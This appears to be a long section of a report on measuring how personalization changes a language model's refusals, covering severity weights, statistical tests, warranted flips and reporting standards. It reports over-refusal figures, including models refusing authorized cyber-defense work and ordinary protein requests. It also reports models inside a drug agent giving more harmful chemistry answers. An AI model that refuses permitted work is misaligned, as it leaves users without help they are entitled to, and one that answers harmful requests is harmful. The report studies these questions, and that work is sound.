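In the invented example, the model newly answered 60 requests and newly refused 60. Suppose 5 of the newly answered requests are severe and have a weight of 100 each, while the other 115 flips have a weight of 1 each. The newly answered requests then total 5 × 100 + 55 = 555, and the newly refused ones total 60. The net change is still zero, but the severity-weighted change is 60 − 555 = −495, almost entirely because of the five severe requests.

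A harmless request has a weight of zero because answering it does no damage. The severity-weighted change therefore doesn't measure over-refusal, which needs a separate metric.

### How much depends on the weights?

The result of −495 comes almost entirely from giving severe requests a weight of 100. With a weight of 10, the newly answered total would be 105 instead of 555, and with a weight of 1,000 it would be 5,055.

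The choice of weight can determine whether the model seems to have become safer. Suppose 80 of the 120 flips had been new refusals and 40 had been new answers, 5 of them to severe requests. If each newly answered severe request counts w times as much as any other flip, the new answers total 35 + 5w, which equals the 80 new refusals when w is 9. The model looks safer with personalization if w is below 9 and more dangerous if w is above 9.

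Published weights are usually much closer together than 1 and 100. *HALF* (2025), a fairness test, counts severe uses of a model three times as much as mild ones. *MME-Safety* (2026) has GPT-4o rate harmful requests from 1 to 10. If an evaluator used those ratings as weights, a catastrophe could count at most ten times as much as the mildest harm. For a test of how chatbots respond to teenagers' mental health problems, Yu and colleagues asked experts to assign weights to four levels of need. The weights were 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

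Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had people grade 1,250 responses from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. The graders found 141 harmful responses, of which 95 were low in severity, 39 medium and 7 high. This table applies different sets of weights to those counts, including two designed for other purposes.

| Weights for low, medium and high severity | Share of total weight from the 7 high-severity responses |
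|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (a simple count) | 5% |
| 1, 2, 3 (from *HALF*) | 11% |
| 0.1, 0.4, 1 (from Yu and colleagues) | 22% |
| 1, 10, 100 (invented) | 59% |

Severity weights also leave out how often people send each kind of request. If real users sent the severe requests only a hundredth as often as the test does, relative to the others, the weight of 100 would shrink to 1 and the two totals in the invented example would be equal again. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real chats. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. Hateful or toxic requests were nearly three times as common, so by this estimate the model would let through about six times as many of them as self-harm requests.

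The likelihood of harm can also depend on the user. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates likelihood and severity on separate seven-point scales. One of its examples of near-certain harm is advising a victim of domestic violence to confront the abuser alone. Under personalization, the same request might therefore deserve different weights for different users.

### Reporting severe requests separately

Evaluators can avoid choosing weights by reporting the severe requests on their own. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 invented requests are severe.

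| Invented example | Requests | Newly answered | Newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| All others | 950 | 55 | 60 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **60** | **60** |

Readers can now see that the model newly answered 10% of the severe requests, and they can apply their own weights. Someone still has to decide which requests are severe, ideally before seeing the results. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) similarly sorts a model's unsafe responses into four levels of harmfulness and reports the share at each level.

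Rerunning a small group of severe requests also takes little compute. Sending 50 requests 100 times each in each of two conditions takes 10,000 runs, which is enough to detect fairly small changes in refusal probability. Small changes matter more for severe requests because a determined user can keep trying. If a model answers a request only 5% of the time, someone who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the attempts are independent.

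### What if no severe request is newly answered?

Suppose the evaluator had instead found no newly answered requests among the 50 severe ones. If the true rate of new answers for such requests is p, the chance of seeing none in 50 independent requests is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. At that rate, we would expect about three new answers per 50 severe requests. With a weight of 100 each, they would count almost five times as much as all 60 newly refused requests combined.

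The upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of requests. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the exact method to safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful responses to the 520 requests in AdvBench, its true rate of harmful responses could still be as high as 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests with no harmful responses.

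Kaur also argues that critics underrate clean results, which can be strong evidence against common failures. If the model newly answered 10% of severe requests, a sample of 50 would include at least one newly answered request 99.5% of the time. A small test still can't rule out rare failures.

These calculations assume that the requests are independent, but benchmark requests often share a template or are paraphrases of one another. A standard correction divides the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of similar requests and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If the 50 severe requests came in five groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 26 independent requests. The upper limit would then be roughly 11%.

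Small samples can also make it unclear whether an apparent increase in harm is real. *PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gave models an invented description of the user's current state, such as how focused the user was. When the prompt also included instructions for adapting to that state, the models failed a basic safety check in 6 of 72 cases, compared with 1 of 72 in the comparison condition. The difference was 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 15.7), so the description and instructions might have had no effect or might have caused a serious increase in failures.

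### Finding and confirming a cluster

Newly answered requests are more worrying when they have something in common, because the model might answer many similar requests outside the test. Researchers call the search for groups of inputs on which a model does worse *slice finding*. As *BehaviorBox* (2025) explains, early methods relied on existing labels, which may not include the one that describes what the inputs in a group share. Later methods group inputs with similar meanings.

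When a model is personalized, the evaluator should group requests both by topic and by the user information the model was given. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 invented requests are self-harm requests about medicines, sent with a memory that the user works in a hospital. They make up 4% of the test but 20% of the newly answered requests (12 of 60). If new answers were spread evenly, this group would have two or three.

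In this example, a high baseline refusal rate can't explain much of why the group stands out. Only requests refused in the baseline condition can be newly answered, so a group with more baseline refusals has more chances for new answers. But even if the model had refused all 40 of this group's requests in the baseline condition, they would be 5.7% of the 700 baseline refusals, and we would expect only three or four new answers among them.

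As with harm categories, the evaluator should confirm the finding by writing new requests about medicines and sending each one without any memory, with the hospital memory, and with an unrelated memory, such as a liking for cooking. If the model answers more often only with the hospital memory, the user's job probably matters. If the cooking memory has the same effect, adding any memory may make the model answer more often. Sending requests on other topics with the hospital memory would show whether the effect is specific to medicines.

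In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automate much of this process for two versions of a model. They group prompts by meaning and split each group in two. One language model reads responses to prompts from the first half and proposes a difference between the versions. A second model then scores how well individual responses to prompts from the second half fit that description, without being shown which version produced them. Finally, the researchers correct for the number of differences tested.

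To check the method, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt one of 36 personas. In every trial, at least one group of unrelated prompts revealed the persona, and on average 65% of the groups did. These personas affected the model's responses on many subjects, so a change limited to a dozen requests would probably be much harder to find.

### Do refusals track risk?

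The 141 protein-design requests in RefusalBench, which Weidener and colleagues ran in May 2026, come in three levels of risk, from ordinary human proteins up to toxins and tightly regulated organisms. The researchers measure how well refusals track risk with Youden's J, a statistic also used to assess medical tests:

J = refusal rate for the riskiest requests − refusal rate for the ordinary ones

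A model's J is 1 if it refuses all of the riskiest requests and none of the ordinary ones, and 0 if it refuses both equally often. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the riskiest requests and 3.0% of the ordinary ones, so its J was 0.787, the highest of the 19 models, though it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate, 94.6%, but its J was 0.038 because it also refused 91.5% of the ordinary requests.

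The study also compares three versions of Claude Opus over 703 matched runs of the same requests.

| Versions compared | Answered to refused | Refused to answered | Overall refusal rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 75.0% → 75.0% | 0.671 → 0.667 |
| Opus 4.6 → 4.7 | 112 | 1 | 75.0% → 90.9% | 0.667 → 0.234 |

Opus 4.7 refused much more often, which made it less useful but no more likely to refuse the riskiest requests, because all three versions refused every one of those. Going by the most common outcome over five runs, 23 requests went from answered to refused, and none went the other way. Of those 23, 21 concerned ordinary human proteins and 2 were at the middle level of risk.

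J depends on which dangerous requests the evaluator chooses. Weidener and colleagues also sent the models 15 requests that explicitly sought harm and had no legitimate research purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96.0% of these, but 17.0% of the riskiest requests in the main set. Its J is 0.922 with the explicit requests and 0.132 with the main set. Legitimate researchers could have sent the main set's riskiest requests, so a perfect score on them isn't necessarily the right goal.

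The main experiment compared models and gave them no information about who was asking. A smaller check with five models and 36 requests included a version that described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher. The two Claude models in this check, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, still refused every request above the lowest level of risk.

An evaluator could calculate J in the baseline and personalized conditions. Suppose the model in the invented example refused all 50 severe requests in the baseline condition and answered five of them in the personalized condition, while its refusals of harmless requests didn't change. J would fall by 0.10, though the overall refusal rate would stay at 70%.

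### When is an answered request harmful?

A request's severity weight measures how bad a full answer could be, but the actual answer may be useless or safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 refused similar shares of the riskiest requests in RefusalBench, 17.0% and 14.0%. However, MiniMax fully answered 64.7% of them, while Gemini fully answered only 16.2% and partly answered another 64.3%.

Nine of the 18 leading models in the study refused fewer than half of the riskiest requests and partly answered at least 10% of them. A partial answer could be either complete instructions with a disclaimer or a redirection to safe information. Weidener and colleagues have not yet measured how much practical help these answers contained.

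Lee and colleagues placed models inside science agents, software that gives a model tools and instructions for scientific work, and measured refusals and harmful responses separately. Like personalization, this changes what surrounds a request but not the model. The table shows results for plain harmful chemistry requests, averaged over three runs, with the models alone and inside DrugAgent, an agent for drug discovery.

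| Model | Refusals, alone → in DrugAgent | Harmful responses, alone → in DrugAgent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.7% → 18.7% | 1.3% → 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.0% → 39.3% | 3.3% → 40.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 89.3% → 25.3% | 6.0% → 14.7% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 46.0% → 8.7% | 2.7% → 1.3% |

All four models refused far less often inside DrugAgent, but the size of the drop was a poor predictor of the change in harmful responses, which ranged from a huge increase to a slight fall. GPT-5.6-Luna had a larger drop in refusals than GPT-5.5 but a much smaller rise in harmful responses.

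Some answers may have been harmless only because their chemistry was wrong. DrugAgent lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 78% to 48%. Lee and colleagues warn that such errors are unlikely to remain a dependable safeguard as models improve. An answer to a severe request is therefore a warning sign even if it is useless today.

Harm ratings also depend on the judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model twelve versions of its instructions, and DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Evaluators should therefore use the same judge and instructions in both conditions.

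Even a fixed judge can miss rare harmful responses. When Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a grader, it caught only 48% of the harm that people had identified in responses, and only 23% of its harm labels were correct. The severity of the request isn't a reliable substitute either, since 32 of the 1,250 prompts were rated safe but got harmful responses. The invented example has only 60 newly answered requests, so people could read all of the responses.

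## When is a change in refusal the right response to the user?

Whether a change in refusal is a mistake depends on what the model should have done with and without personalization. If the right decision is the same for a stranger and a known user, a change means the model was wrong in exactly one of the two cases, so personalization either introduced an error or corrected one.

The right decision can depend on the user. General dieting advice is safe for most people but could make an eating disorder worse. If a model gives the advice when it knows nothing about the user but refuses when it knows the user has an eating disorder, it has made no mistake, even though the request looks harmless. Giving the advice in both cases would be a mistake, but the flip rate wouldn't include it because the model's decision didn't change.

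| Right decision, baseline → personalized | Example | Newly answered | Newly refused | No flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse → refuse | Making a nerve agent | Error introduced | Error corrected | Right or wrong both times |
| Answer → answer | Killing a Python process | Error corrected | Error introduced | Right or wrong both times |
| Answer → refuse | Dieting advice, user with an eating disorder | Wrong both times | Right both times | Wrong once |
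| Refuse → answer | Samples of a dangerous virus, verified vaccine researcher | Right both times | Wrong both times | Wrong once |

A flip is warranted if the right decision changes with the user and the model's decision changes in the same direction. All other flips are unwarranted, even those that correct an error, because the information about the user gave no reason for the change.

### Requests that are unsafe only for some users

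The benchmark U-SafeBench, from *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025), tests whether models refuse when an answer would be unsafe for the particular user asking. It defines a response as user-specifically unsafe if it is safe for the general population but creates a risk for a particular group of users. For example, most people who ask how long a person can go without eating are just curious, but the answer could harm someone with anorexia. A model has user-specific safety if it recognizes such cases and refuses.

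The benchmark pairs 157 user profiles, which describe medical conditions or criminal records, with 1,507 instructions that the model should refuse for the user described. Some instructions are questions, and others ask an AI agent to do something, such as buy a product that the user's condition rules out. Another 429 cases reuse these instructions with a harmless profile, such as a healthy adult with no criminal record, and the model should comply. The safety score is the share of harmful cases that the model refuses, and the helpfulness score is the share of harmless cases in which it complies.

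| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 17.2% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.4% | 91.8% |
| **Average of 18 models** | **18.6%** | **81.6%** |

The 18 models did worst when the user's own health was at risk. On average, they refused 42.7% of the instructions that risked assisting illegal or unethical activity, but only 10.3% of those that risked physical harm. All 18 date from 2024 or earlier, so current models might do much better.

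At least one model seems to have had relevant knowledge that its answers did not reflect. When the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet first write guidelines on what to avoid with the particular user, its safety score rose to 83.5% and its helpfulness rose slightly. Across 15 models, the same method raised the average safety score only from 21.3% to 28.0%.

The two scores don't show how often a model changed its decision with the user. If both sets contained the same mix of instructions, a model that ignored the profiles would refuse equal shares of each, and its scores would add up to 100%. The average scores add up to 100.2%, but this doesn't establish that the models mostly ignored the profiles, because the two sets probably contain different mixes. Gemma 2 27B refused 38.0% of the harmless cases and only 17.2% of the harmful ones, which would be very odd if the mixes were the same. It refused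 65.7% of the harmful questions and 0.2% of the harmful agent tasks, so a larger share of questions in the harmless set could explain the result. Comparing each harmless case with the harmful case it came from would avoid this problem.

### Which requests should flip?

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PALETTE*, give a more formal account of when the right decision depends on the user. Let G be the set of requests that general safety rules permit, and U the set that is legitimate for one particular user. They divide all requests into three groups:

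- Safe requests are in both G and U.
- Allowed requests are in U but not in G. General rules forbid them, but this user has a legitimate reason to make them.
- Disallowed requests are outside U.

The disallowed group includes requests that are wrong for everyone and requests that general rules permit but the user's circumstances rule out. For example, dieting advice is safe for most users but disallowed for someone with an eating disorder.

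The model should answer this user's requests if they are in U and refuse the rest. If answering only the requests in G is right for a stranger, the model should newly answer only the requests that are in U but not G, and newly refuse only those that are in G but not U. If the two sets are identical, every change in refusal is unwarranted.

These definitions don't specify how to determine what belongs in U. Tan and colleagues assume that the company running the model has already checked the user's credentials. In their example, a vaccine researcher asks about a sample of Nipah virus. An ordinary chatbot usually has only the user's own claims about their credentials.

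### Pairs in which the right decision changes

*Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) tests models on cases where the decision should always change. The researchers trained a guard model that reviews each action an AI agent proposes and decides whether to execute it, ask the user first or refuse. Both cases in each test pair have the same task, proposed action and history, but only one includes a memory of the user, which changes the correct decision.

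In one example, an agent is about to create a public link to a document, with no password or expiry date. One user's memory records that links to this document need both, so the guard should ask the user. Another user's memory records approval for a password-free link to the same document, so the guard should let the agent go ahead.

The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 69, so there were probably 69 pairs. The last column of this table shows the same kind of bounds as before, applied to the two accuracy figures.

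| Model | Correct without memory | Correct with memory | Pairs with both decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 88.4% | 87.0% | 75–87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 56.5% | 29–57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | 52.2% | 22–52% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.9% | 37.7% | 0–38% |

A model that never changes its decision between the two versions of a pair can get at most one of them right, so its scores with and without memory can't add up to more than 100%. If Claude Opus 4.7 had ignored the memories, its 72.5% without memory would have limited it to 27.5% with memory. It scored 56.5%, so it did use them, though not reliably. Qwen3.5-4B's scores add up to only 82.6%, so it could have ignored the memories completely.

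Chen and colleagues trained Safety Sentry, a version of Qwen3.5-4B, on 7,767 examples labeled using the same rules as the test, while the other models in the comparison got only short written instructions. The result shows that a small model can learn to adjust its decisions to the user, but some of its lead over the larger models may come from knowing the rules better.

The test also provides little evidence about warranted changes in refusal. Most of the flips Chen and colleagues describe are between executing an action and asking about it. Under their rules, no memory can make a forbidden action acceptable. If a memory contains a claim of standing approval to leak data, the guard should treat it as a sign of an attack.

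### Counting warranted and unwarranted flips

Fairness researchers have developed separate scores for treating groups differently when a model should and when it shouldn't. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks counted any difference in how groups are treated as a fault. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for different treatment. For example, a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

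One of their scores is the share of these questions on which the model correctly distinguishes between the groups. The other falls when the model also makes distinctions that it shouldn't. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on the older kind of test but rarely above 0.75 on either new score. Telling models to be unbiased usually made them miss more real differences, while encouraging them to notice differences led them to make more unwarranted distinctions.

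We can count refusal flips in a similar way. Suppose the right decision depends on the user for 100 of the 1,000 requests in the invented example. Of these, 50 should become answers and 50 should become refusals. Models A and B still have 60 new answers and 60 new refusals each, and Model C has no flips.

| Invented example | Warranted flips made | Warranted flips missed | Unwarranted flips | Flip rate |
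|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 | 30 | 12% |
| Model B | 10 | 90 | 110 | 12% |
| Model C | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

A perfect model would have a flip rate of 10% here, so a lower flip rate isn't always better. Models A and B both have a flip rate of about 12%, but A responds to the user far better. It flipped on 90% of the 100 requests that called for a flip and on 3.3% of the other 900. Model B flipped on 10% of the first group and 12.2% of the second, so its flips were no more common where they were warranted. Run-to-run variation alone could produce that pattern.

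An evaluator could also report that 75% of Model A's flips were warranted (90 of 120), but this figure depends on the mix of requests. If only 10 of the 1,000 requests called for a flip and Model A flipped at the same rates, it would make 9 warranted flips and 33 unwarranted ones. The figure would then drop to 21%. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of request avoids this problem. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) does this with some of Wang and colleagues' questions, reporting accuracy separately for those that require a difference and those that require equal treatment.

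A model can miss a warranted flip because it doesn't use the information it has about the user, or because it lacks the knowledge that a product is dangerous for people with the user's condition. For a similar reason, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) leaves out Wang and colleagues' fact-based questions, since a wrong answer might only show a lack of knowledge. These counts also treat every flip as equally important, so evaluators may want to weight flips by severity.

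All of this requires someone to judge which decision is right for each user. In *PSG-Agent*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of about 2,900 cases in which the user's profile determines whether an agent should allow or refuse a request. They wrote 132 by hand and used GPT-4o to generate the rest. Four AI safety researchers then checked 200 cases. They rated the decision's quality as high in 172 cases and medium in the other 28, and rated 158 cases as highly sensitive to the profile. But only one person rated each case, so the check doesn't show how often experts would disagree.

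### Should refusals depend on the user?

The main argument for letting refusals depend on the user is that the same answer can have different consequences for different people. Wu and colleagues give the example of over-the-counter painkillers, which are fine for most adults with a headache but can seriously harm someone who takes blood thinners.

In *Safe for Whom?*, a judge model rated the safety of health and money advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The responses scored about 5 out of 7 when the judge had no information about the user, but about 3 when it was given information showing that the user was highly vulnerable. The researchers didn't validate the judge against human ratings, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Including up to five facts about the user in the request didn't fully close the gap, so a model given relevant information may still not adapt its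 advice enough.

People's jobs can also give them good reasons to ask for things a model would normally refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorized cyber defense competition and found models refused 12.2% of the time. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. The difference persisted even when users explicitly said they had authorization.

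A model that refuses security experts less often can be misled, because anyone can claim to be one. Suppose a claim is true with probability q, and that answering does an amount of good b if it is true and an amount of harm h if it is false. Answering is worthwhile on average only if qb > (1 − q)h. If the harm is 100 times the good, q has to be above 99%. If a claim reliably gets users dangerous answers, more attackers will make it, which lowers q.

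The objection that users may lie is much weaker for claims that make a model more cautious. Few people would gain anything by pretending to have an eating disorder, and the false claim would only cause the model to withhold some dieting advice. So it is reasonable to require less evidence before a model starts refusing a request than before it starts answering a dangerous one. These added refusals offer limited protection, though, because users can often avoid them by turning personalization off.

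A model also needs to know which users are vulnerable before it can protect them. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of AI companions, notes that companies can estimate or verify a user's age, but often can't observe vulnerability without using sensitive information about mental health. It suggests alternatives such as asking new users why they want a companion, without trying to diagnose them.

Another objection is that demographic traits shouldn't affect what people can get from a model. The dialect study found large differences in refusal between stated racial identities. These are hard to defend, since the requests were harmless and the user's race had no bearing on whether to answer them. Wang and colleagues argue against ignoring group differences, but their questions are about the people described in them, not the user. Their argument therefore doesn't justify giving users of different races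 different access.

A plausible rule is that a user's trait should affect whether a model refuses only if it changes the likely consequences of that particular answer. For example, pregnancy is relevant to a question about buying wine but not to one about filling in a tax form. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) similarly argues that risk depends on how a user's attributes interact with the situation, not on the attributes alone.

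Even this rule leaves hard cases. In U-SafeBench, a model should refuse when a user convicted of arson asks for the best way to start a fire quickly. The conviction is relevant to the risk, but the user may only want to light a campfire, and the refusal would mostly affect users who disclosed their convictions.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids these questions by basing refusals on the request instead of the user. Its criteria include how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users would send such a request. Users don't have to prove who they are, but a model that followed this approach perfectly would behave like Model C, making no unwarranted flips but missing every warranted one.

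The choice of policy can greatly change a model's score, even when its responses stay the same. Suppose 45 of Model A's 90 warranted flips were from refusal to answer, and all 50 requests that should have flipped this way relied on unverified claims about the user's job. An evaluator who thinks such claims should never turn a refusal into an answer would count those 45 flips as unwarranted. Model A would then have 45 warranted flips, 5 missed ones and 75 unwarranted ones, and the share of its flips that were warranted would fall from 75% to 37.5%.

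## What must a report show before it can claim that safety is unchanged?

Many claims that safety is unchanged rest on a test that found no significant difference, but a test with few requests can easily miss a large difference. Suppose an evaluator sends a model the same 100 requests in each condition and finds 8 newly answered and 4 newly refused (invented figures). McNemar's test gives 1.33, below the 3.84 needed for significance. But the 90% confidence interval for the net change in the refusal rate runs from −9.7 to +1.7 percentage points, so the rate might have fallen by almost ten points.

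To claim that safety is unchanged, the evaluator has to show that any difference is small. Most public evaluations of compressed models are too small to show this. Of the 1,707 paired results that Singh collected, 1,207 (71%) neither showed a significant difference in accuracy nor established that the difference was under 2 points. The published counts also imply that 11 pairs showed a significant difference and established that it was under 2 points.

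### Equivalence testing

In an equivalence test, the evaluator declares an equivalence margin, the largest difference they will treat as negligible. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall at least as large as the margin and the other to rule out a rise that large. If both succeed at the 5% level, the evaluator can claim equivalence within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

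The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing any results, based on how much extra harm would be acceptable. If users sent a million harmful requests, even a two-percentage-point fall in the refusal rate would mean 20,000 more answers.

In Singh's audit of published claims, the number of evaluations that looked too small depended heavily on the margin. With a margin of 2 points for every claim, one of 12 looked too small. When Singh instead used the largest difference each source had reported as its margin, five did. Singh later withdrew the second version because a measured result isn't a standard set in advance.

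### How many requests does the test need?

We can score each request +1 if it is newly refused, −1 if it is newly answered and 0 if it doesn't flip. The average score is the net change. Every flip has a squared score of 1, so when the net change is close to zero, the variance of the scores is almost exactly the flip rate. The standard error of the net change is therefore about √(flip rate ÷ n), where n is the number of requests.

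To rule out a rise as large as the margin, the estimated net change plus 1.645 standard errors has to be below the margin. If the true net change is zero, the estimate will exceed 0.842 standard errors only 20% of the time. A margin of 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors therefore gives an 80% chance of success, and the same reasoning applies to a fall. Solving for n gives Singh's planning formula:

**n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate ÷ margin²**

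With a flip rate of 12% and a margin of 2 points, n is about 1,855. At this sample size, the chance of passing each one-sided test is 80% when nothing has changed on average. The chance of failing each is 20%, and it is impossible to fail both at once, so the chance of passing both is only 60%. Singh describes 1,855 as the number needed for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing overall, but that takes about 2,570 requests.

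The figure of 1,855 is right for a non-inferiority test, which only has to rule out a change in one direction. Such a test may be enough for harmful requests, where a rise in refusals isn't a safety problem.

The required number of requests grows quickly as the margin shrinks. By the same formula, a 1-point margin requires about 7,420 requests and a 3-point margin about 825. The test also needs more requests if there is a real difference within the margin. If the true net change is 1 point and the margin is 2, they are only 1 point apart, so the test again needs about 7,420.

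Comparing the same requests in both conditions takes far fewer requests. If the evaluator used different requests in each condition, and the refusal rate were 70% in both, the evaluator would need about 6,500 requests per condition by the same formula, instead of 1,855.

The flip rate also affects the required sample size more than the test's difficulty does. Singh found that at a 2-point margin, a typical comparison of compressed models needs 2,164 questions from the general exam MMLU but 749 from GPQA, a harder science test, because fewer answers flip on GPQA. For refusals, borderline requests will probably require larger samples than clearly harmful ones.

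### Passing the test with 120 flips

In the invented example, the model answered 60 of 1,000 requests that it had previously refused and refused 60 that it had previously answered. The net change is zero, with a standard error of √(0.12 ÷ 1,000), or 1.1 points, so the 90% interval is 0 ± 1.8 points. The result passes an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, even though 120 outcomes changed.

The result barely passes. If the counts had been 61 and 59, the interval would have reached 2.002 points and the test would have failed. But a larger sample wouldn't reveal the problem. With 10,000 requests, 600 newly answered and 600 newly refused, the interval would narrow to ±0.6 points, and the model would pass even a 1-point test despite 1,200 changed outcomes.

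More flips make the average refusal rate harder to measure, but testing enough requests can always make up for that. By Singh's formula, a test with a 2-point margin would need only about 7,700 requests even if the model flipped on half of them. An equivalence test of the average can therefore show that two refusal rates are close even when the model refuses different requests.

### A limit on newly answered harmful requests

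The share of requests that are newly answered equals half the flip rate minus half the net change in the refusal rate. Keeping the net change within 2 points in either direction therefore limits that share only if the flip rate is also limited. With a flip rate of 40%, for example, between 19% and 21% of requests could be newly answered.

A claim that safety is unchanged needs a separate limit on the rate at which the model answers harmful requests it refused before personalization. The evaluator sets this limit in advance, then checks that the upper confidence bound on the measured rate is below it. Severe requests need their own, stricter limit.

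The overall limit has to allow for run-to-run variation. With a rerun flip rate of 8%, running the same condition twice on 1,000 requests would produce about 80 flips between refusing and answering. About half would go each way, so the model would newly answer about 40 requests, or 4%. An overall limit of 2% would therefore fail a model that hadn't changed.

This table applies three declared limits to the invented example, assuming that all 1,000 requests are harmful and 50 of them are severe. The upper limits are one-sided 95% confidence limits.

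| Invented example | Declared limit | Result | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net change in refusals | Less than 2 points either way | 0 points (−1.8 to +1.8) | Yes |
| Newly answered, all requests | Below 5% | 6% (upper limit 7.4%) | No |
| Newly answered, severe requests | Below 1% | 10% (upper limit 20%) | No |

A test with 50 severe requests could not have met the 1% limit, because even with no new answers the upper limit would be nearly 6%. Meeting it requires at least 299 severe requests if there are no new answers, or 473 if there is one.

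The evaluator can also subtract the effect of chance. The flip rate is the average rerun flip rate plus the mean squared change in refusal probability, so the newly answered share can be written as:

newly answered share = ½ × (average rerun flip rate + mean squared change − net change)

In the invented example, half the rerun flip rate accounts for 4% of requests, which leaves an excess of 2%, or 20 requests. When the average refusal rate hasn't changed, this excess is half the mean squared change. Squares are never negative, so changes in opposite directions can't cancel out.

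Requiring a model to meet several limits doesn't make a false claim of safety more likely. If the true rate for severe requests is above its limit, the chance of wrongly passing that test is at most 5%, so the chance of passing all the tests is at most 5% too. The evaluator therefore doesn't need the Bonferroni correction, which is for cases where any one significant result would count as a finding. However, adding tests makes an unchanged model more likely to fail at least one.

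These limits cover only changes between refusing and answering. A model might answer a harmful request in both conditions but give far more dangerous detail in the personalized one. Evaluators should therefore apply the same kind of limit to responses that are harmful only in the personalized condition.

### What published claims leave out

Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. The claims came from research papers, official model descriptions and software vendors' documentation. None of the 16 had a margin set in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six cited a number measured afterward.

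None released the outcomes for individual questions in the tests behind its claim, though three did for other tests. So nobody outside the organizations could count the flips or rerun the comparison.

Five of the claims came with too little information for Singh to judge whether the evaluation was large enough. Of the other 11, ten were based on enough questions for a 2-point margin by Singh's formula. The paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ used 1,838 questions, but the formula required 2,010. That result depends on a flip rate that Singh had to estimate from other models. The main weakness was therefore incomplete reporting, not the size of the evaluations that Singh could assess. Singh doesn't describe any of the claims as false, and 16 sources are too few to represent the field.

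Singh proposes a five-line reporting standard for such claims. This table lists the five lines and adapts each to personalization.

| Singh's standard | Version for personalized refusals |
|---|---|
| Declare a margin | Also declare limits on newly answered harmful requests, overall and for severe ones, and name the harm categories in advance |
| Run the paired equivalence test at that margin | Send the same requests with and without user information, and test the net change and the newly answered limits |
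| Report flips beside the net change | Give newly answered and newly refused counts separately for each category and for severe requests, with rerun flip rates for both conditions |
| Compare the sample size with the number required | Do this separately for severe requests |
| Release item-level results | Release each request's outcome in every run, for every user tested, without publishing dangerous text |

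The standard should apply to the whole method of measurement, so the report should also identify the refusal judge and instructions the evaluator used. In one of Singh's checks, changing how the software extracted answers from the same responses raised a model's score on school mathematics problems from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Evaluating personalization also requires a sample of users. If an evaluator tests ten randomly chosen users and none has a particular problem, that problem could still affect about a quarter of all users. The report should give counts for each user, not just pooled totals.

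### Releasing results without releasing dangerous prompts

Item-level results can be useful without the text of the requests. A table could list each request's number, harm category, severity and outcome in each run. Readers could then count the requests whose outcome changed, repeat the statistical tests and apply their own severity weights. They couldn't check whether a request belonged in its category, so the evaluator might let vetted researchers read the full text.

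The evaluator can also publish a hash of each request, a short code computed from its text. Anyone with authorized access to the text could then confirm that nobody had changed it. Singh's public release similarly provides links, hashes and a program for retrieving the audited documents, but omits the documents themselves, some of which had no license allowing republication.

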